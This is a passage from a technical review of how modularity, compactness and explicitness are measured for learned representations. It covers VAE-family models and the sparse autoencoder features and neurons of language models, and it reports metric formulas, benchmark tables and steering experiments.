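| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| DCI modularity | 0.46 | 0.47 |

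The advantage of single-neuron classification is large when all the datasets are taken together but small on 3D Shapes alone. 3D Shapes is the more informative comparison because the models performed close to chance on the other two datasets. The result supports single-neuron classification as a predictor of this one ability, but it gives little evidence about keeping the criteria apart, since the score assumes one latent per factor.

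### Scores from logical definitions

Zhang and Sugiyama translate a logical definition into a number by replacing "equal" with a distance, "for all" with a maximum or a mean, and "there exists" with the smallest achievable value. A distance of 0 then guarantees that the property holds.

For modularity, one version fixes a factor, varies the others, and measures the variance of the latent assigned to that factor. In the running example, this variance is 0.0625 for each of z1 and z2, for a total of 0.125. Zhang and Sugiyama convert a distance x into a score e⁻ˣ, which gives 0.88 here. This calculation needs no probe, and a gradient-based method can train on it directly.

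They also built ten codes by formula, and their modularity scores were perfect for exactly the codes that satisfied the definition, including the constant one. DCI modularity gave the constant code a score of 0, so in practice it can penalise a lack of information as well as mixing.

The guarantee covers only perfect scores. Intermediate scores depend on the scale of the latents, so shrinking z1 and z2 to a tenth of their size would raise the score from 0.88 to 0.999 without unmixing anything. The definition also assigns latents to factors in advance, so a perfect code with the factors in another order would fail until someone reordered it.

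### Exclusivity

Julka and colleagues propose a modularity score that applies the formula of their compactness score to latents instead of factors. The formula subtracts the root mean square of the other values from the largest value, so a latent with the row (0.75, 0.25, 0) would score 0.57. Noise does not lower the score, because the values are fractions of the information the whole code contains about each factor. A small neural network estimates the mutual information without bins.

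To combine the latents, they add the scores of all latents with the same main factor, cap each factor's total at 1, and average over the factors. (The published formula takes the larger of the total and 1, which must be a mistake for the smaller, since it would give every code at least 1.) Copies of a factor do not lower this score, but a lost factor contributes 0, so a code that keeps one factor in ten gets about 0.1. This removes the false impression that Joshi and colleagues criticise, but it combines modularity with coverage again.

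### What a sound report contains

No score passes every test, so readers need enough detail to see which errors could affect a result. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best general choice, provided that researchers tune the forest by cross-validation. Whatever the choice, a sound report would include:

- **Separate scores.** Modularity, compactness and explicitness each need their own number, beside informativeness from a strong probe to show whether any factors are missing.
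- **The method.** This means the formula, the source of the table, the type of probe and its settings, and how the researchers chose them.
- **The size of the problem.** Readers need the numbers of factors, latents and samples, the rule for removing dead latents, and any known dependence between factors.
- **Results for each factor.** A mean cannot show whether a model does moderately well on every factor or fails completely on a few.
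- **Control codes.** Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random code with the same numbers of latents, factors and samples. Scoring the true factors as a code gives the other end of the scale.
- **The spread over repeated runs.** With 10,000 samples, DCI scores from a random forest typically differ by about 0.03 from their value on a much larger sample, so a gap of 0.02 between two models means little.

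## Trade-offs between the criteria in trained models

The code (a, b), with one latent for each of two independent binary factors, is modular, compact and explicit. A code can therefore meet all three criteria, at least when there are enough latents and no factor is periodic. Yet trained models that score well on one criterion often score badly on another. The cause could be the training objective or the number of latents.

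### The first comparisons

Eastwood and Williams trained four models with ten latents each on their teapot pictures. The table sets the random-forest errors given earlier beside the average modularity and compactness:

| Model | Error | Modularity (D) | Compactness (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| VAE | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| β-VAE, with β at 6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
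| InfoGAN | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Among the three neural networks, the error rises with modularity and compactness, but three models are too few to establish a trade-off, and principal components do worst on every measure. The gap between the VAE and the β-VAE also depends on the probe. With the lasso, the β-VAE is slightly less modular (0.66 against 0.67) and less compact (0.59 against 0.62) than the VAE.

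InfoGAN's larger error probably comes from its objective, which rewards latents that can be recovered from generated pictures. An autoencoder's latents must keep enough information to rebuild a real picture, but InfoGAN's training doesn't require its latents to describe a real picture completely. In later experiments by Hsu and colleagues, an InfoGAN was again more modular than a plain autoencoder (0.50 against 0.40) but less explicit (0.57 against 0.81).

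Ridgeway and Mozer were the first to clearly report a trade-off. They trained β-VAEs with β at 1, 2, 4 and 8 on sprites, small pictures of video-game characters whose identity combines seven factors, such as hair, armour and weapon. As β rose, modularity improved and explicitness got worse. Their own training method, the F-statistic loss, beat all of these models on both criteria, so the trade-off was not inherent in the sprite data.

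### What the β penalty removes

Chen and colleagues split the penalty that β multiplies into three parts: the information the latents carry about each picture, the dependence between latents, and the distance of each latent's distribution from a standard Gaussian. Raising β increases the weight on all three. The penalty on dependence is the usual explanation for the gain in modularity, while the penalty on information can cause the model to drop factors that barely change the picture.

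A linear example shows how this works. Suppose that the factors are normally distributed, that each changes the picture along its own direction, and that the decoder is linear and treats pixel errors of variance s² as noise. The β-VAE then does best by leaving an error of βs² on each factor it encodes, and it drops any factor whose effect on the picture has a variance below βs². The table gives the fraction of a factor's variance that a linear probe recovers from a sampled code:

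| β | Strong factor (variance 100s²) | Weak factor (variance 4s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0 |

If the code is the mean of the encoder's distribution rather than a sample from it, the weak factor can be recovered perfectly at β = 2 but not at all at β = 4. Both kinds of code mainly lose information about factors that change few pixels, so the size of the trade-off should vary between datasets.

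Results in *L-VAE* fit this expectation. The table compares a VAE with a β-VAE, with β set to 4 on Falcor3D and 2 on the other datasets. Falcor3D shows a rendered living room, and Isaac3D shows a robot arm in a rendered kitchen. The table uses Kim and Mnih's measure of modularity.

| Dataset | Modularity, VAE to β-VAE | Explicitness, VAE to β-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
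| MPI3D | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.41 to 0.36 |
| Falcor3D | 0.42 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Isaac3D | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.56 to 0.54 |

Modularity rose on all four datasets, but explicitness fell on only two. On dSprites, the reconstruction loss doubled while explicitness improved, so the measured factors can become easier to read from a code even when reconstruction gets worse.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of β, however, because the researchers tuned the batch size and the length of training separately for each model. A larger β cannot explain why the β-VAE reconstructed images better than the VAE on Falcor3D, with a loss of 105 against 215.

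The explicitness score in these comparisons does not separate lost information from information that is hard to read, but the I and E scores of Eastwood and colleagues do. With neural-network probes, they found:

| Dataset | Model | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Cars3D | VAE | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
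| Cars3D | β-VAE | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

On MPI3D, the β-VAE was much more modular and compact. It lost a little information, but the rest was about as easy to decode as before. This agrees with the linear example, in which β removes information without making the rest harder to decode.

*Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025) applies several older disentanglement methods to radio signals. Their modularity was high, but their explicitness was only about 0.1 on one dataset, POWDER. On the same dataset, the paper's own method reached an explicitness of 0.9994 and a modularity of around 0.9. The paper suggests that the older methods failed to capture all the relevant factors.

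### Separating classes on two latents

The F-statistic loss works on labelled pairs of classes, such as characters with brown hair and characters with black hair. For each latent, it compares the variation between the class means with the variation inside the classes:

s = (n₁ + n₂ − 2) × Σ nᵢ (z̄ᵢ − z̄)² / Σ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢ)².

Here zᵢⱼ is the latent's value for picture j of class i, z̄ᵢ is the mean value over the nᵢ pictures in class i, and z̄ is the overall mean. If the two classes had the same mean and normally distributed values, s would follow an F distribution. The loss uses the probability Φ that a draw from this distribution is smaller than the observed s. When the classes are well separated, Φ is close to 1.

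For each pair of classes, the method finds the d latents with the highest Φ and sums −ln Φ over only those latents. For two classes of five pictures each, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, a latent's term in the loss is 0.22 if the class means are 0.5 apart on that latent, 0.02 if they are 1 apart, and below 0.001 if they are 2 apart. Training therefore largely stops pushing classes apart once they are reliably separate.

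For the sprites, Ridgeway and Mozer used 22 latents and grouped the characters in each training batch by a single unnamed factor. They set d to 2, so two hair colours had to differ on only two latents, and the loss did not reward spreading hair colour over the other 20. A method that had to separate the classes on every latent would mix all the factors in every latent.

Ridgeway and Mozer acknowledge that the comparison with the β-VAE is not quite fair, because the β-VAE trains without labels. But a version of their model trained with weaker supervision, which revealed only whether two pictures showed the same character, still beat every β-VAE on both criteria.

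The comparison of the F-statistic loss with two other losses trained on the same labels is better evidence. The F-statistic loss gave the most modular codes on both sprites and small NORB. Its codes were also the most explicit on small NORB, while on sprites all three losses gave close to the maximum explicitness. The gain in modularity therefore came from the loss and not just from the labels, and explicitness did not fall.

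The experiment favours this conclusion in two ways. Training with the F-statistic loss stopped when explicitness on validation data was best, whereas β-VAE training stopped when reconstruction no longer improved. Ridgeway and Mozer also did not report compactness, and the F-statistic loss works against encoding each factor in a single latent because it rewards separation on two.

### Quantized latents and Tripod

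QLAE, the quantized autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues, needs no labels. Each latent can take only ten learned values, and an unusually strong penalty keeps the network's weights small. With so few values per latent, the encoder has to represent each picture with a combination of values from several latents. The weight penalty favours simple decoders, and the simplest decoder for such a code gives each value the same meaning in every combination.

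The next table gives averages over four datasets. Every model had twice as many latents as there were factors, and the explicitness score comes from a linear probe. β-TCVAE is a variant of the β-VAE that puts the extra weight only on the penalty for dependence between latents.

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
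| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Quantization nearly doubled the modularity of the plain autoencoder without lowering its average explicitness. Removing the weight penalty reduced all three scores, to 0.63, 0.81 and 0.48, so the penalty involved no trade-off between them.

QLAE was less compact than the two VAEs, probably for two reasons. Some factors have up to 40 values, too many for a single ten-value latent, so QLAE spread them over several latents. QLAE's objective also doesn't discourage copies of a latent, while the β-VAE and β-TCVAE objectives penalise them because copies are completely dependent.

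Hsu and colleagues say they do not understand why the method works so well. They also worry that it suits the benchmarks too closely, because the datasets' factors and the method's latents are both discrete.

Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, combined quantization with two penalties. One discourages dependence between latents, as in β-TCVAE. The other discourages decoders in which the effect of one latent depends on the value of another. If changing the size latent altered a picture differently for each hue, for example, this penalty would be high. The researchers reran the earlier methods in the same code:

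| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| QLAE | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Tripod, 12 values per latent | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Tripod, 144 values per latent | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

With 12 values per latent, Tripod matched or beat both earlier methods on every average. One code can therefore combine QLAE's advantage in modularity with β-TCVAE's advantage in compactness, and each method had only one of these because of what it trains for. QLAE's modularity fell from 0.76 in the first paper to 0.68 in the second paper's rerun, so one can conclude little from comparing scores across separate papers.

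The last row of the table comes closest to a controlled test of the trade-off. Only the number of values per latent changed, which doubled each latent's maximum capacity from 3.6 to 7.2 bits. Explicitness rose slightly, while modularity fell sharply. On MPI3D alone, explicitness rose from 0.84 to 0.97 and modularity fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

But the gain appeared only with linear probes. With random forests, average informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.88. The penalties had been tuned for 12 values, and retuning them might have recovered some of the lost modularity.

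More recent work continues to raise several scores together. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) reports that its model scores 0.85 for modularity on 3D Shapes, against 0.8 for QLAE, and 0.61 for compactness, against 0.52, with almost perfect explicitness for both. The differences are about as large as the confidence intervals. The compactness ranking also depends on the metric, since the new model is more compact than the β-VAE by InfoC (0.61 against 0.47) but less compact by DCI completeness (0.41 against 0.55).

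### Longer codes

Code length can change the scores even when the objective stays the same. Eastwood and colleagues trained plain autoencoders of five lengths on MPI3D, which has seven factors, and scored them with neural-network probes:

| Latents | I | E |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Lengthening the code up to ten latents mainly adds information. Lengthening it further adds almost none, but makes the information much easier to read. The shortest code has a slightly higher E than the ten-latent code because E covers only the information that a probe can recover at all.

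Part of the gain at 100 and 500 latents comes from the larger number of weights in the probe. A linear probe has one weight per latent, so it has 50 times as many weights for a code of 500 as for a code of ten. The capacity scale doesn't reflect this difference because it includes only the parameters beyond those of the linear probe. Eastwood and colleagues point out this advantage of longer codes, and found that the gap between short and long codes narrowed when the probes had more training data.

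A longer code can also have higher measured modularity. With a random forest as the probe, the raw pixels of MPI3D have a D of 0.84, against 0.39 for the β-VAE, although pixels are the usual example of an entangled code. The forest can probably use the few pixels, out of thousands, where one factor dominates, such as those in a corner that shows only the background colour. With neural-network probes, the D of the raw pixels is only 0.22.

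Compactness more often falls as codes get longer. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) tests codes of 10, 20 and 30 components, all of which exceed the number of factors. On 3D Shapes, informativeness stayed at 0.999 while completeness fell from 0.79 to 0.70 and then 0.69. Each factor was spread over about 1.6 effective components in the shortest code and 2.8 in the longest. Completeness also fell on a simulated version of MPI3D, but it rose on Cars3D, where informativeness rose too.

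### What each criterion buys

Which trade-off to accept depends on how someone will use the code. Eastwood and colleagues tested this with 30 codes from autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs, half with 10 latents and half with 50. They made up 14 tasks on MPI3D. In seven of them, a probe had to predict a weighted sum of the factors, with random weights between 0 and 1. In the other seven, it had to decide whether a given factor was above its median. The correlations between each score and average performance were:

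| Probe | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Random forest, depth at most 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

(The paper gives the correlation for C with linear probes as 0.28 in one place and 0.03 in another. The smaller value fits its other results better.)

The 0.96 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the tasks are close to what E measures. If a linear probe can recover every factor, it can also recover any weighted sum of them, and a threshold on one factor is almost as simple. E is calculated from a curve that starts with a linear probe, so E and the task results measure nearly the same thing. The mix of long and short codes probably strengthens the correlation further.

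Modularity matters much more with forests, as expected, because they split on one latent at a time. D's correlation was even slightly higher than E's (0.81 against 0.78) when calculated on ranks instead of values. The low correlations for I are partly due to a lack of variation, since nearly all the codes contained more than 93% of the available information.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues ran a harder test, using puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing, which the solver must choose from six options. In each row, one to three factors stay constant, and the right answer continues the pattern. The researchers trained 360 encoders on two datasets, held the encoders fixed, and trained ten puzzle-solving networks on each.

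Early in training, the measures of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih were the best predictors of accuracy. DCI modularity predicted it slightly less well, and the compactness scores, MIG and SAP, were only weakly related to it. After 100,000 training steps, the relationship between these scores and accuracy had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error was a better predictor. Modular codes thus seem to help a network learn faster without necessarily improving its final accuracy. Even early training used many examples, however, since 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles.

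The puzzle task also suits some scores better than others. The two scores that best predicted puzzle accuracy test what happens to a code when one factor stays fixed and the rest vary, and solving the puzzles requires noticing that same pattern. The study did not score explicitness separately. Simple classifiers that read single factors from the codes did better on codes that led to higher puzzle accuracy, so some of the benefit credited to modularity may come from explicitness.

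High scores on familiar combinations of factors do not guarantee that an encoder will handle new combinations, although researchers also hope that modular codes will help with this. Eastwood and Williams used all pictures of strongly red teapots seen from above only for testing. The forest's average error on these pictures was 0.15 for the VAE, 0.16 for the β-VAE and 0.31 for InfoGAN, although InfoGAN had the highest modularity and compactness. InfoGAN did worst on the amount of red, where its error rose from 0.14 to 0.63.

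Building the separation into the network can work much better. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), an architecture that processes the factors separately reached 100% accuracy on unseen combinations in I-RAVEN, another set of puzzle pictures. Ordinary networks mostly had perfect accuracy on familiar combinations but did not exceed 70% on new ones. This supports modular processing, but it is weaker evidence that a higher modularity score for a learned code helps in the same way.

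### Objective or code size

The trade-off between modularity and explicitness seems to come mainly from the objective. It appeared when researchers kept the number of latents fixed and either raised β or allowed more values per latent. The F-statistic loss and Tripod largely avoided it.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) applies independent component analysis to the code of a plain autoencoder. With almost no tuning, the resulting code scores about as well as some of the best specialised models on modularity, explicitness and compactness. The added step is a linear map, and an invertible linear map does not change what an unpenalised linear probe can recover. This step can therefore increase modularity without reducing explicitness, so the autoencoder's explicitness did not depend on its low modularity.

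Dividing a code into groups does not have to make it less explicit. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that infers a robot's actions from video and divides its code into four groups. A linear probe recovered the actions more accurately from this code than from the undivided codes of earlier models. The divided code also scored much higher on modularity (0.86 against at most 0.58), but the researchers treated each earlier code as a single block, which cannot separate anything.

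The conflict between modularity and compactness depends more on code size. If a code has more active latents than factors, it cannot be perfect on both criteria. But the objective influences how many latents stay active. An early version of Tripod used a decoder penalty that grew whenever the model shrank a latent, so training favored keeping spare latents in use. The final version removed this effect, and compactness rose from 0.44 to 0.59 and modularity from 0.68 to 0.78. Hsu and colleagues attribute the gain in compactness to the model being able to switch off latents, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

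Size has the clearest effect on explicitness, since the plain autoencoders became easier to decode as they grew from 10 to 500 latents under the same objective. The extra latents matter little to someone who only trains linear probes. But using 500 latents for seven factors is a poor choice for someone who wants to inspect or change single latents, because ten already held 99% of the information.

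## The three criteria applied to features of language models

Researchers who study language models deliberately use codes with thousands of latents. The coordinates of a model's activations usually respond to many things at once, and the hope is that a longer code can give each of them its own latent. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. As Anthropic's researchers describe it on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector with a linear map and sets all negative values to zero:

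f = max(0, Wx + b).

A linear decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each coordinate of f. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the values in f, so that only a few are active for any one input. These coordinates, which researchers call features, are the latents of this code. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the feature's decoder vector determines what it adds to the rebuilt activation.

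### Four factors in generated sentences

Ordinary text has no list of true factors, so Aaron Mueller and colleagues generated their own for *From Isolation to Entanglement*, published in December 2025. They wrote a grammar that produces English sentences with four labelled factors: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. They could control how often science sentences were positive in the training data, and they kept the factors uncorrelated in the test data.

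They ran the sentences through two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four types of autoencoder on the activations:

- The ReLU type follows the formula above.
- The Top-K type keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- SpADE activates a feature according to the distance between the activation and a learned point, so it can represent factors that no straight boundary separates.
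- The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences.

For comparison they used the raw activations, an autoencoder with random weights, public autoencoders trained on ordinary text, and linear probes trained with labels.

The first test identified the single feature that correlates best with each factor value. Labelled probes scored much higher than the features until the correlation between the factors reached 0.9. The SSAE features were the least sensitive to correlation, and their score held steady even when science and positive sentiment always occurred together in training.

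Mueller and colleagues computed the DCI scores to find out why single features did worse than the probes. Modularity, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of autoencoder, but not for the raw activations. Compactness was low throughout. Most features were thus sensitive to only one of the four factors, but each factor was spread across many features.

The modularity result covers only those four factors. A feature that responded to both science and cooking would still count as modular, because the sentences have no label for cooking. Code length may also have raised the score, since *Who Guards the Guardians?* found that DCI modularity rises with the number of latents even when every latent is a mixture. Mueller and colleagues take the high informativeness and explicitness to mean that the features equal the factors up to a linear map, but the theorem behind this requires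 the number of latents to equal the number of factors. The scores do support the claim that simple probes recover all four factors almost perfectly.

### How many features share a factor

The completeness formula in the paper's main text doesn't give the base of its logarithm. The base can't be e, because a factor spread equally over ten features would then score 1 − ln 10 ≈ −1.3, and the paper gives 0 as the score for a factor spread over every feature. The base is almost certainly the number of features, because an appendix marks the entropy with the symbol for the feature vector and the code follows that of Eastwood and colleagues.

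The completeness score therefore rises with code length, as in the earlier examples. In a code of 10,000 features, completeness is 0.75 when ten features are equally important and 0.50 when a hundred are. So a given low score is stronger evidence of spreading in such a code than in a code of ten latents.

Mueller and colleagues also measured the spreading directly, using probes limited to k features. Performance levelled off at about ten features for most autoencoders, but was still rising at 50 for ReLU autoencoders.

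Ten features would not by themselves explain a low completeness score, but the restricted probe measures only how few features are enough. Completeness measures how widely an unrestricted probe spreads importance across all the features, including copies and chance traces. Suppose ten features share 80% of the importance equally and the other 9,990 share the rest equally. Completeness is then 0.55, the same as for 66 equally important features.

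### Splitting, absorption and composition

Mueller and colleagues read the low compactness as feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a broad feature in a small autoencoder as split if several features in a larger one together activate on the same inputs, with little overlap. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for punctuation marks splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, and no general punctuation feature remains. Each of the three is modular because it encodes only punctuation. The factor "punctuation" is no longer compact, but a linear probe can still recover it by adding the three features.

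Feature absorption fits the criteria less well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it with an example from work by Chanin and colleagues. A feature for words that start with S is active on most such words but not on "short", because a feature for the word "short" is active instead and its decoder vector includes part of the general feature's decoder vector.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, and both features are active at strength 1 on the word "short". The penalty is then 2. If the vector for "short" instead points halfway between the two, that feature alone can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also from Chanin and colleagues, shows that, in general, absorption lowers the penalty and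 leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

Absorption makes "starts with S" slightly less compact, because reading it now takes two features, but the loss is easy to miss. If a probe gives the "short" feature 1% of the importance, completeness in a code of 10,000 features is still 0.99, even though the general feature fails on every occurrence of the word "short".

The damage to modularity is greater, at least on the conditional measure of Dorrell and colleagues. A feature that exactly matched "starts with S" would have the row (1, 0), because it adds no information about "short" once the first letter is known. The absorbed feature does add information, because if the word starts with S and the feature is inactive, the word must be "short". Its row is (1, 1), the worst possible, however rare "short" is.

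To detect absorption, Chanin and colleagues train a linear probe for the general factor and look for inputs on which the probe responds strongly, the feature for that factor is inactive, and another active feature points in the probe's direction. They found mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with more absorption in longer and sparser codes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that these rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and lack an estimate of false positives.

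The penalty also favours composite features because they reduce the number of active features. For example, a red triangle can activate one red-triangle feature instead of separate features for red and for triangles. If two colours and two shapes are equally common and independent, the red-triangle feature carries 0.31 bits of information about colour and the same amount about shape, so it isn't modular at all.

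| Case | Features | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | comma, period, question mark | yes | no | yes |
| Absorption | starts with S except "short", "short" | no | almost | yes |
| Composition | red triangle, red circle, blue triangle, blue circle | no | no | yes |

In all three cases a linear probe recovers the broad factors by adding features, so high explicitness doesn't rule out any of them. Mueller and colleagues found high modularity, which suggests that composition of their four factors was not common.

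### A defect or a finer set of factors

Several recent papers treat splitting as a fault. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls it a pathology that gets worse as the autoencoder grows. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training penalty for similar features that are active together, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction.

But splitting can also be an improvement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a feature that is active on "bank" in both senses splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. This split increases modularity because the original feature mixed two meanings.

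The punctuation example is harder to judge. Finer labels would restore compactness, as they did for the lamp, but whether they are warranted depends on how the model uses commas, periods and question marks. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* proposes that a unit with a single meaning must correspond to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and that dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, separate features are justified if commas and question marks lead to different continuations, but wasteful if later layers treat all punctuation alike.

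The four labels of Mueller and colleagues can't show whether the ten or so features that a probe needs for "science" each respond to a different scientific word. They might, because most of the grammar's word-generating rules have more than ten options. Labels for individual words would settle the question. Relabelling is a much weaker answer to absorption, because hardly anyone would list "starts with S, except for *short*" among the factors of English text.

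### Changing one feature

Changing a feature that carries only one factor might be expected to change only that factor in the model's output. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering. For each factor value, they took the feature that correlated best with it, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and let the model continue from the altered activation. Linear probes on the last layer measured the change in the log odds of every factor value. Since the features were modular but each factor was spread across several features, they expected that steering might change its target too little, but they did not expect it to affect other factors.

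Their selectivity score divides the change in the target value by the sum of the changes in all values of the other factors, with signs ignored. A score of 1 means that the side effects add up to exactly as much as the intended effect, and higher scores are possible. The mean scores were:

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
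| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Steering moved the target in the right direction. But on average, the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect in every row, and about four times as large in the worst row. The best individual features did better, scoring up to 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect.

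The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Its denominator sums seven to nine factor values, so at a selectivity of 0.25 each moves about half as much as the target. A push towards the past tense is also a push away from the present, and the ratio counts both. A factor that occupies many features may respond only weakly to one of them, which lowers the numerator. Five times the highest observed activation is also far outside the range the later layers normally receive. Even so, a side effect half the size of the intended one is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change a single property.

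Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a factor in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the output probes. The effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

When they changed two features at once, the log odds changed by almost exactly the sum of the changes from each feature alone, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

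### Why modular detection does not give modular effects

If the later layers respond roughly linearly, side effects should add up. Suppose the science feature raises the log odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, while the sentiment feature raises the same log odds by 0.5 and 2. Changing both features raises them by 2.5 and 3. The two features don't interact, but each affects both factors, so finding that two features don't interact is not evidence that either is selective.

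DCI modularity describes which factors in the input determine when a feature is active. Steering tests how the feature affects the output, and this effect depends on the feature's decoder vector and on how later layers use it. A feature may be active only for science and still have a decoder vector that overlaps with a direction later layers use for sentiment. Other features may cancel this overlap in ordinary sentences, but not when someone changes that feature alone.

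Some side effects of steering may be correct. If scientific writing uses the passive more often, a good language model should make the passive more likely when it detects scientific text. A feature for science would then affect voice because the model had learned a real pattern in English. The steering test doesn't distinguish this from an accidental overlap.

The additivity may not extend to other interventions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors to add to a model's activations. Each vector alone steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have this property, so the result shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common.

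### Single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because single neurons seemed too mixed to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not natural units for human understanding because many respond to unrelated inputs. These neurons are the hidden units of a model's feed-forward blocks. Each adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

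The raw activations that scored badly in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues were coordinates of the residual stream, not these neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, the residual stream coordinates can be mixed while the neurons are mostly modular.

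During 2026, evidence grew that neurons are more usable than they had seemed. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features for tracing a model's computations. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

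This estimate concerns a weaker form of modularity than the one defined earlier. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The earlier latent a − b carries both factors, but its two poles are clean because each sign corresponds to one factor.

Cammarata adds that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single factor. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training also "do it yourself", which could be called one factor or several. In image models, Cammarata found that small networks have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks have neurons for specific cars. This looks much like feature splitting, and suggests that some splitting reflects the finer distinctions networks make when they have more capacity.

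*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examined what neurons do in the computation of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were mixed. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This second result is evidence of sparsity, which is separate from the three criteria because a code of composite features such as "red triangle" could be just as sparse.

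In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks mixed if judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same thing in both cases.

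This reverses the pattern in the steering test, where features had modular inputs and mixed effects. The two results are compatible because Shone and Dunlap interpret what a neuron directly adds, whereas Mueller and colleagues measured the effects of a very large change after the later layers had processed it. A neuron could add only "John" and still affect several factors through the later layers.

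Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So facts are not compact, though their parts are readable, as with a factor that is a sum of parts. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this gap if harmfulness occupied many neurons, although the labels must also help.

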